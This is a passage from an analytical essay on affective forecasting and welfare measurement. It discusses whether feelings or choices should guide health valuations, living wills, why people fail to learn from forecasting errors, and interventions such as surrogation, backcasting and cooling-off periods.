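If Kahneman is right, public valuations could direct money to the wrong conditions. Damschroder and colleagues' participants rated paraplegia as worse than severe pain, so a health service that followed their ratings would do more to prevent a year of paraplegia than a year of severe pain. But Kahneman lists chronic pain and depression among the conditions that people don't adapt to.

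To measure suffering more directly, Kahneman and his colleagues asked people to divide a day into episodes and say how they had felt in each. They called an episode unpleasant if its strongest negative feeling was more intense than its strongest positive one. American women spent about 18% of their time in unpleasant episodes, and the tenth of people who suffered most accounted for close to 40% of that time. Kahneman concluded that a government trying to reduce suffering should focus first on mental illness and chronic pain.

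A defender of feelings can also answer the objection about spinal injuries. An injury can cause months of distress before the person adapts, and it can distress their family. A full account of experienced utility would include this distress, so it would still give a government reason to prevent such injuries. The answer is weaker for an imagined patient who adapts overnight and has no family. Most people would probably still think that this patient had lost something by becoming unable to walk.

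Advocates for disabled people might question that intuition. *Adaptation and illness severity* describes the view that disability is a difference that doesn't in itself make life worse, and reports the complaint that most people don't understand life with a disability. If healthy people are wrong about how disability feels, they may also be wrong that it is "patently undesirable", as Loewenstein and Ubel call kidney failure and paraplegia. The willingness of some patients to give up time for a cure is better evidence that their lives lack something, unless they also overestimate how happy a cure would make them.

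A patient's happiness may mean different things depending on how they adapted. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* mentions people who learn to use a walking stick or take up a gentler sport, and others who expect less of themselves. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of the arguments for asking patients or the public, includes an argument about a slave who is content and even prefers slavery to freedom, although slavery still harms the slave's interests. The example casts doubt on choices as well as feelings, because the slave would choose to remain a slave. It applies better to a patient who has given up hope of leaving the house than to one who has learned to get around in a wheelchair.

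Kahneman later counted life satisfaction too, which he found had a correlation of only about 0.4 with experienced happiness. On this view, a colostomy could harm a patient because of how they feel when they think about it, even if they seldom do.

### A defence of choice

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose to keep choice as the standard but exclude choices made when something went wrong in the chooser's brain. Their approach could handle the case of an alcoholic who, straight after drinking, asks others to keep alcohol away, but demands a drink once the craving returns. If craving distorts the alcoholic's thinking, we should honour the earlier request, and we can decide this without knowing whether drinking makes the alcoholic happy.

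Loewenstein and Ubel doubt that this would work in practice. Suppose a couple intend to use a condom but don't when they have sex. A brain scan would show that they were aroused, but not whether arousal had made them choose badly. Loewenstein and Ubel suspect that we side with the earlier intention because we think the couple will be better off for following it. In that case, we are already using a judgement about welfare to decide which choices count.

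It is also hard to apply the standard to choices made by people who failed to foresee that they would adapt. Excluding these choices would rule out a great many decisions about illness, perhaps including patients' own time tradeoffs, but counting them would keep the errors that made choice unreliable.

Another option is to give people better information and then accept what they choose. Ubel and colleagues tested how well this might work by asking people to choose between two hypothetical operations for colon cancer. The first cures 80% of patients without complications, and the other 20% die. The second also cures 80% without complications, but only 16% die, and 4% survive with one of four complications, such as a colostomy or long-lasting diarrhoea. Over 90% of people said they would prefer each complication to death, which makes the second operation better. Yet most chose the first, and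 it was hard to change their minds.

Here we can criticise the choice without measuring anyone's feelings, because it conflicts with what the same people said they preferred. The remaining 10% are a harder case, because their choice of the first operation was consistent with their preferences. They said they would rather die than live with a colostomy or with a wound that took a year to heal. Loewenstein and Ubel still distrust that preference, because most people with colostomies feel almost as good as healthy people.

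A defender of choice can reply that people have a right to make such decisions even when they are wrong about what will make them happy. Loewenstein and Ubel largely agree, and say that doctors should tell patients how various outcomes would feel but let them decide on any grounds they like. But patients can have a right to make a decision that is bad for them, such as refusing a colostomy that would leave them better off.

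### How to combine them

Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that judgments of welfare have to draw on both feelings and choices, and that how to combine them depends on the situation. They recommend informed choice for decisions people make for themselves. For decisions a government makes for everyone, such as how to divide a health budget, they suggest assembling a random group of citizens. Experts would tell the group how people in various circumstances really feel, and the citizens would then discuss what else matters and propose a policy.

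In both cases, people who know the evidence about feelings make the final decision, so the proposal is closer to a standard based on choice than the word "both" suggests. It also depends on people believing the evidence and using it. The adaptation exercise left time tradeoffs unchanged, which gives some reason to doubt that they would, though *Sick but satisfied* gives some reason for hope. Even dialysis patients don't seem to realise how much they have adapted.

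Kahneman thought researchers should report several separate measures and policymakers should take responsibility for weighing them. He was unconvinced by attempts to have people weigh feelings against other values themselves by answering a single question. Reporting the measures separately shows where they disagree, which a single QALY figure does not. But it gives a health minister no rule for what to do when patients' moods favour spending on depression and the public's choices favour spending on paraplegia. Loewenstein and Ubel at least say who should decide and what those people should know first.

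### Living wills

In a living will, a person states which treatments they would accept or refuse if illness later left them unable to decide. Most people who write one while healthy must therefore predict how much they would value living in a condition they have never experienced. Loewenstein and Schkade cite a survey that asked people whether they would go through a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer. Only 10% of healthy people said yes, compared with 42% of cancer patients.

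If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 32 people in every 100 would refuse the treatment while healthy but accept it once they had cancer. While healthy, they may not foresee how much they would value three more months, or how bearable life as a patient could be. But the survey compared different people, and some of the patients may have already agreed to chemotherapy, which would give them a reason to think it worthwhile. Others may have been too frightened of dying to consider how the treatment would feel.

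Neither percentage measures how good the extra three months would be. A patient could accept chemotherapy and regret it every day, so the survey shows a conflict between two sets of choices rather than between choice and feeling. Bernheim and Rangel's approach might favour the healthy person, who is calm, or the patient, who knows more about being ill. To decide between them, we would need to know whether fear distorts patients' choices more than ignorance distorts healthy people's.

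A patient who is well enough for chemotherapy can usually speak for themselves, so nobody needs to consult a living will. The harder cases involve people who can no longer decide but can still feel. Suppose a woman writes that if she develops severe dementia, doctors should not treat her for pneumonia. Years later she has severe dementia but seems to enjoy her meals and the radio. Then she catches pneumonia. Her experienced utility favours treatment, but her earlier choice rules it out.

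Her reasons for refusing treatment matter. If she refused because she expected to be miserable, she seems to have been wrong, and treating her would serve the purpose she had in mind. But if she didn't want her life to end in years of dependence, her enjoyment of the radio doesn't show that she made a mistake. Doctors can't tell which reason she had from a list of unwanted treatments alone, so a living will is more useful if it also explains why the person would refuse them.

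## Why do forecasting errors persist, and what reduces them?

To learn from a wrong forecast, people have to notice that it was wrong, which means remembering both what they expected to feel and what they felt. They then have to recognise that the same lesson applies to the next situation. Errors can therefore persist even though most adults have lived through many disappointments, purchases and holidays.

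### Misremembered predictions

*Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* (Meyvis, Ratner and Levav, 2010) tested whether people remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were. Three days before the Super Bowl, students predicted how happy they would be five days after the game if their team lost. On the fifth day, they rated their happiness and tried to recall their prediction. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 fans of the losing team. They ran a similar study with 73 supporters of John McCain, who predicted how happy they would be about the result a week after the 2008 election if Barack Obama won.

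In another study, students predicted how much they would enjoy a jellybean of a middling flavour right after their favourite flavour and after their least favourite. At a second session within a month, they ate the jellybeans in both orders and rated them by marking a line. The table shows how many millimetres apart the two ratings were.

| | Predicted | Experienced | Remembered as the prediction |
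|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness after the Super Bowl defeat (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 4.89 | 4.47 |
| Happiness about Obama's victory (1 to 9) | 1.89 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Effect of the previous jellybean (mm) | 29.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 |

Memory errors hid just over half of the forecast error for the football game, about two-thirds for the election and nearly nine-tenths for the jellybeans.

McCain's supporters had made predictions close to the bottom of the scale, so even random memory errors would tend to make the recalled predictions higher. But another experiment suggests that people's current feelings also influence what they remember. In June 2008, 52 students recalled how happy they had expected, back in February, to be if Obama won the Democratic nomination. Those listening to cheerful Mozart recalled an average forecast of 6.75 out of 9, compared with 5.54 for those listening to sombre Mahler. The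 difference was barely significant, and the students had not recorded a forecast in February, so some may never have made one.

Meyvis and colleagues also tested whether misremembering predictions keeps people from learning from their errors. Forty students named an important purchase they were considering and predicted how happy they would be at the end of the semester with and without it. They expected the purchase to make a large difference, but the 11 who bought the item ended up no happier than the 29 who didn't. Students who remembered their predictions fairly accurately then lowered their estimate of how much purchases affect happiness by 0.71 on a seven-point scale, compared with only 0.27 for those who remembered them badly.

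In the jellybean study, the researchers left 22 students' original forecasts on top of their papers, where the students would see them, and gave the other 31 no reminder. Everyone then made the same kind of forecast about ice cream. Among the reminded students, the predicted effect of the previous flavour was 31.8 millimetres smaller than it had been for jellybeans. Among the others, it was only 11.9 millimetres smaller.

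Judging by the published averages, the reminded students started with larger forecasts, of about 41 millimetres compared with 30, so they had more room to reduce them. But they also ended with smaller ones, of about 9 compared with 18, and 9 is close to the effect that students had experienced with jellybeans. The reminder seems to have helped, though the students didn't eat the ice cream, so their forecasts couldn't be checked against experience. Meyvis and colleagues suggest keeping a record of one's forecasts or explaining them to someone else. This takes little effort, so it is worth trying even though the evidence comes from one small experiment.

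### Misremembered experiences

People can also misremember the experience in a way that makes their forecast seem more accurate than it was. Meyvis and colleagues cite a study of the 2000 presidential election in which voters overestimated how much the result would affect their happiness, and later remembered being as strongly affected as they had predicted.

The Happier Lives Institute reports that after a transplant, kidney patients remembered their earlier quality of life as much lower than they had rated it at the time. The transplant had improved their lives less than they had expected, but this memory error would have made the improvement look larger.

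Memory also gives too much weight to the best or worst moment and to the end, as it did for the colonoscopy patients. Suppose a traveller predicts that a two-week holiday will average 8 out of 10. One day is a 9, the last day is an 8 and the other twelve are 5s, so the average is 5.5. If the traveller remembers the holiday as the average of its best and last days, it will seem to have been an 8.5. The forecast was 2.5 points too high, but the traveller will think it was slightly too low and may book another two-week holiday.

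### Lessons that people don't apply

People can remember an experience correctly and still not change their minds. Loewenstein and Schkade attribute this partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits one's theory and to dismiss evidence that doesn't. Someone who believes that a pay rise brings lasting happiness may remember the cheerful week after the last one and blame the weather for the dull month that followed.

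Situations also rarely repeat exactly. Loewenstein and Schkade give the example of a person who underestimates their hunger on one occasion, their sexual desire on another and their curiosity on a third. All three mistakes could come from the hot-cold empathy gap, but the person is unlikely to see a connection between them.

Some errors also prevent the experience that would correct them. *The hedonic expectancy gap*, an article on why people fail to take up healthy habits, argues that people who expect exercise to be more unpleasant than it is may never start. By contrast, people who overestimate how much they will enjoy exercise will find out when they try it.

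People do sometimes learn from their forecasting errors. The headache sufferers in Rachman and Eyrl's study adjusted their forecasts after each error. They avoided most of these obstacles to learning because the same kind of pain soon came back.

People may also learn to correct their predictions of fear. Telch and colleagues, in *Mis Match of Fear*, cite a study by Rachman and Bichard in which people tended to predict less fear or panic after overestimating it. But they also tended to predict less after an accurate prediction, when they had no error to correct, so some of the change may come from growing less afraid with practice.

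It is less clear whether familiarity alone is enough to reduce errors. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases*, which used virtual reality, found that people made smaller errors in predicting how aroused they would feel in situations that occur more often in everyday life. But the emotional situations were also rarer than the neutral ones, and the correlations between frequency and error were no longer significant when pleasant, unpleasant and neutral situations were analyzed separately.

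### Asking someone who has been there

If people can't easily learn to imagine the future better, they could rely less on imagination. According to a grant summary on Grantome for a project by Gilbert and Wilson, attempts to improve people's mental simulations have had disappointing results. The summary recommends surrogation, which means using the report of someone who is having or has had the experience as one's own forecast.

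Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues tested surrogation in 2009 with speed dates. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes how female students each spent five minutes with one of eight men. Before the date, some women used the man's photograph and profile to predict how much they would enjoy it, while others used another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed meeting him. After predicting, each woman saw the information she had missed, so they all began the date with the same information.

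The women who used another woman's report made errors about half as large as those who used the profile. Yet 75% of the women thought the profile would have given the better forecast, and 84% would have preferred a profile for predicting a future date. Only 25 women made forecasts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that someone would supposedly use to classify their personality. Half read descriptions of three personality types and predicted how they would feel about being assigned to each. The others made their predictions knowing only how one other student had felt about being assigned to the least flattering type. The researchers then assigned everyone to that type. Knowing the other student's reaction reduced the forecasting error by 63%.

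In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert concluded that people are better off knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience than knowing anything about the experience itself. That conclusion is much broader than the evidence, which covers two brief events in the lives of students at one university. People making real decisions also usually have both kinds of information.

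Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, asked 591 people without experience of kidney disease how happy they would be after living with an illness for a year. One group read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. A second group was not told what the illness was and learned only that ten people who had it rated their happiness at an average of 6.5 out of 9. A third group received both the description and the average rating.

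| Information given | Happiness expected after a year |
|---|---|
| Description of the illness | 3.83 |
| Description and patients' average | 4.36 |
| Patients' average only | 5.69 |

If 6.5 is the right answer, adding the patients' average to the description removed only about a fifth of the error. The third figure is harder to interpret, because people who didn't know which illness they were considering may have imagined a milder one.

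A later experiment avoided this problem by using an invented illness and invented averages of 3, 5 or 7. When people knew only the average, raising it from 3 to 7 raised their own forecasts by 1.9 points. When they had also read a description of symptoms, the same increase raised their forecasts by only 0.8. Basing the average on 1,000 patients instead of ten made no difference, so sample size doesn't seem to explain why people who read the description gave the average less weight.

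Ignoring another person's report is sometimes sensible. Suppose people's enjoyment of a film varies with a standard deviation of σ. If a viewer uses the average rating of n randomly chosen strangers as a forecast, then

typical error = σ√(1 + 1/n)

The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error. With σ = 15 on a scale from 0 to 100, it is about 21 points when the forecast is one stranger's report and 16 when it is the average of ten. If the viewer's own forecasts are 10 points too high on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 12, the typical error is √(10² + 12²), or about 16. This viewer would do better with their own forecast than with one stranger's report, and about as well with the average of ten.

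Gilbert accepts that surrogation works badly when people's reactions vary widely, but according to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), he thinks this is rare. He predicts that two random people who ranked all possible human experiences would agree on 99% of the order. This may be true, since nearly everyone prefers a good meal to a broken leg. But that agreement is less helpful for choosing between two films or two jobs, which would be close together on the list. A friend with similar tastes is a better guide for these choices.

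Answers also depend on who gives them and when. People who chose to buy a tent may like camping more than the person asking them. Former colostomy patients think much worse of life with a colostomy than current patients do. Someone deciding on an operation should therefore try to hear from a range of people who are living with the result, including those who regret it.

### Changing the order of the questions

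A person can predict in two ways how they will feel next week after an exam result. They can start with the moment they get the result and think ahead to next week, or start with next week and then add the result. Ebert, Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Forecasting and Backcasting*, call the first method forecasting and the second backcasting. Both use the same information but lead to different predictions.

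In one study, 99 students predicted how they would feel in a week if they won $1,000 for car expenses or had to pay $1,000 for repairs. On a scale from 1 to 9, backcasters predicted 7.28 after winning and 4.46 after paying, a difference of 2.8 points. Forecasters predicted 6.77 and 5.16, a difference of 1.6 points.

Ebert and colleagues did not measure how anyone later felt, so their results do not show that forecasting is more accurate than backcasting, even though people usually overestimate the effect of events. In another study, forecasters overlooked relevant information. They expected to be about as happy two weeks after getting the highest mark in the class as two weeks after doing much better than expected, while backcasters distinguished between these results. Backcasters also took into account whether the day they were predicting was a Saturday or a Monday, which forecasters did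 not.

Ebert and colleagues suggest that starting with the event and starting with the future date, known as backcasting, suit different situations. Someone who buys a vintage car and wants to predict how they will feel in a month should start with the date if their first car rally falls on that day. But a taxpayer who starts with Christmas and then adds April's tax bill may imagine a gloomy Christmas, although they will probably have forgotten the bill by then. Trying both orders would at least show how much a forecast depends on the method. People given no instructions made predictions similar to those of backcasters, so starting with the event may be the more useful check.

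Defocusing exercises, such as the diary that moderated football fans' forecasts, draw forecasters' attention to the rest of their lives. Sobel Misieczko (2025), in *Testing The Efficacy Of A Defocusing Intervention To Improve Affective Forecasting Accuracy*, tried one with younger and older adults before the 2024 US presidential election. Participants predicted how pleasant and intense their feelings would be, then reported their actual feelings afterwards. The exercise did not make the predictions more accurate.

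Sobel Misieczko had hoped the defocusing exercise would reduce differences between the age groups, because earlier work suggested that older adults focus more narrowly on the event. Older adults were more accurate than younger ones when their candidate won and less accurate when their candidate lost. An exercise that moderates everyone's forecasts suits this pattern poorly, since some forecasts were already fairly good. The result doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it is a reason not to rely on defocusing for elections.

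Researchers could test Meyvis and colleagues' suggestion in a daily study like Moeck and colleagues' by showing half the participants their past forecasts each evening alongside what they had felt.

### Waiting, trying and choosing the moment

Changing when and how people decide may be easier than changing how they imagine the future. A cooling-off period gives buyers time to change their minds. In the tent example, a camper who visited the shop once had a 10% chance of buying a tent that wasn't worth the price. If the shop required the camper to confirm the order on a second day, with weather unrelated to the first day's, the chance would fall to 1%.

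The same rule would harm campers for whom the tent is worth buying. If they undervalue it on one day in ten, they would leave without it 10% of the time under the old rule and 19% under the new one, because undervaluing it on either occasion would stop the purchase. They could come back later, but they would lose some of the camping season.

Most cooling-off periods let people cancel a purchase instead of requiring them to confirm it. This saves a step for buyers who still want the product, but probably prevents fewer mistakes, because people grow attached to what they have taken home or never get round to cancelling. Loewenstein and Schkade cite research showing that rebates attract many buyers but that very few send in the claim form.

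Customers return winter clothes slightly more often when they ordered them on a cold day, which suggests that some people use returns to undo a mistake. But this difference can't show how many mistakes a cooling-off period would prevent, or how many satisfied customers would have paid less if the shop hadn't had to cover the cost of returns.

A trial period replaces part of the forecast with experience. Even a short trial can change a decision, as half a minute in ice water did for Read and Loewenstein's participants.

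A trial helps less when the first days are unlike the later ones. The tent that lost 1% of its value each day would average 97% of its first-day value over a one-week trial and 63% over the full 100 days, so the trial would teach the buyer almost nothing about how quickly the pleasure fades. A trial can also make something seem worse than it will become, as may happen with an hour in a wheelchair or a week with a new instrument.

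Keeping the option to return something can also reduce the pleasure of owning it, as it seemed to do for the students choosing posters in Gilbert and Ebert's study. For those who had chosen well, being able to change their mind slightly reduced their enjoyment without leading to a better poster.

People often advise making important decisions when calm. This makes sense for a purchase that someone will mostly use when calm, but calm people can misjudge pain or craving, as the heroin patients who had just received their medication seem to have done.

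Projection bias causes no error when people decide in the same state they will be in when they experience the outcome. So it is better to plan next week's lunches when hungry and to choose a car in ordinary weather. Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment supports this only in part, because many people changed their choice at the last minute even when they were sated both times.

Waiting for the right state can also be harmful. Someone newly diagnosed with cancer might choose more wisely after the shock has passed, but the cancer may grow in the meantime.

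### When should others step in?

Loewenstein and Schkade thought education might help with errors that come from mistaken theories, such as not knowing that people often grow to like familiar things. They expected it to help less with empathy gaps, because knowing that a craving will be strong isn't the same as feeling it. They cited programmes that took young offenders to a maximum-security prison to frighten them, and driving lessons that simulated a low-speed crash. Such programmes usually had weak and short-lived effects, and some were counterproductive.

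Education can still help people avoid situations they would handle badly. A recovering alcoholic who can't imagine the craving they will feel at the office Christmas party may still know enough about cravings to stay at home.

Overriding people's choices is harder to justify. Loewenstein and Schkade acknowledged in 1997 that governments already did this with compulsory pensions, drug laws and some consumer protection, but they judged researchers' understanding of forecast errors "far too preliminary" to justify more. They also worried that one intervention would lead to others, and wanted governments to reserve such policies for dire circumstances.

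Later research has not removed the first concern. Researchers still disagree about how much people overestimate their feelings about particular events, and an average error can't identify which people are wrong. Suppose a share p of people would choose badly, a rule would save each of them a harm h, and it would cost everyone else c. The rule does more good than harm only if

p × h > (1 − p) × c

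If one person in ten forecasts wrongly, a rule does more good than harm only if it helps that person more than nine times as much as it harms each of the others. A two-day wait before an expensive purchase could pass this test if it prevented enough mistakes, because it would only slightly inconvenience other buyers. A ban would be much harder to justify, since nine people in ten would lose something they were right to want.

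Even when an expert knows that someone's forecast is wrong, it may be unclear what would benefit that person. Loewenstein and Schkade ask whether a doctor should add a medically unnecessary period of milder pain to the end of a procedure because the patient will then remember the procedure more favourably. The added pain would make the experience itself worse, and the patient would probably refuse it if asked. To add it, the doctor would have to decide that the memory matters more than the experience and override the patient's own answer.

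They also ask whether governments should ignore people's fears of global warming because people will adapt better than they expect. Even a correct prediction about adaptation would not be enough to answer this, because those who die in a heatwave can't adapt to it, and people may object to losing a coastline or a species for reasons other than how they expect to feel.
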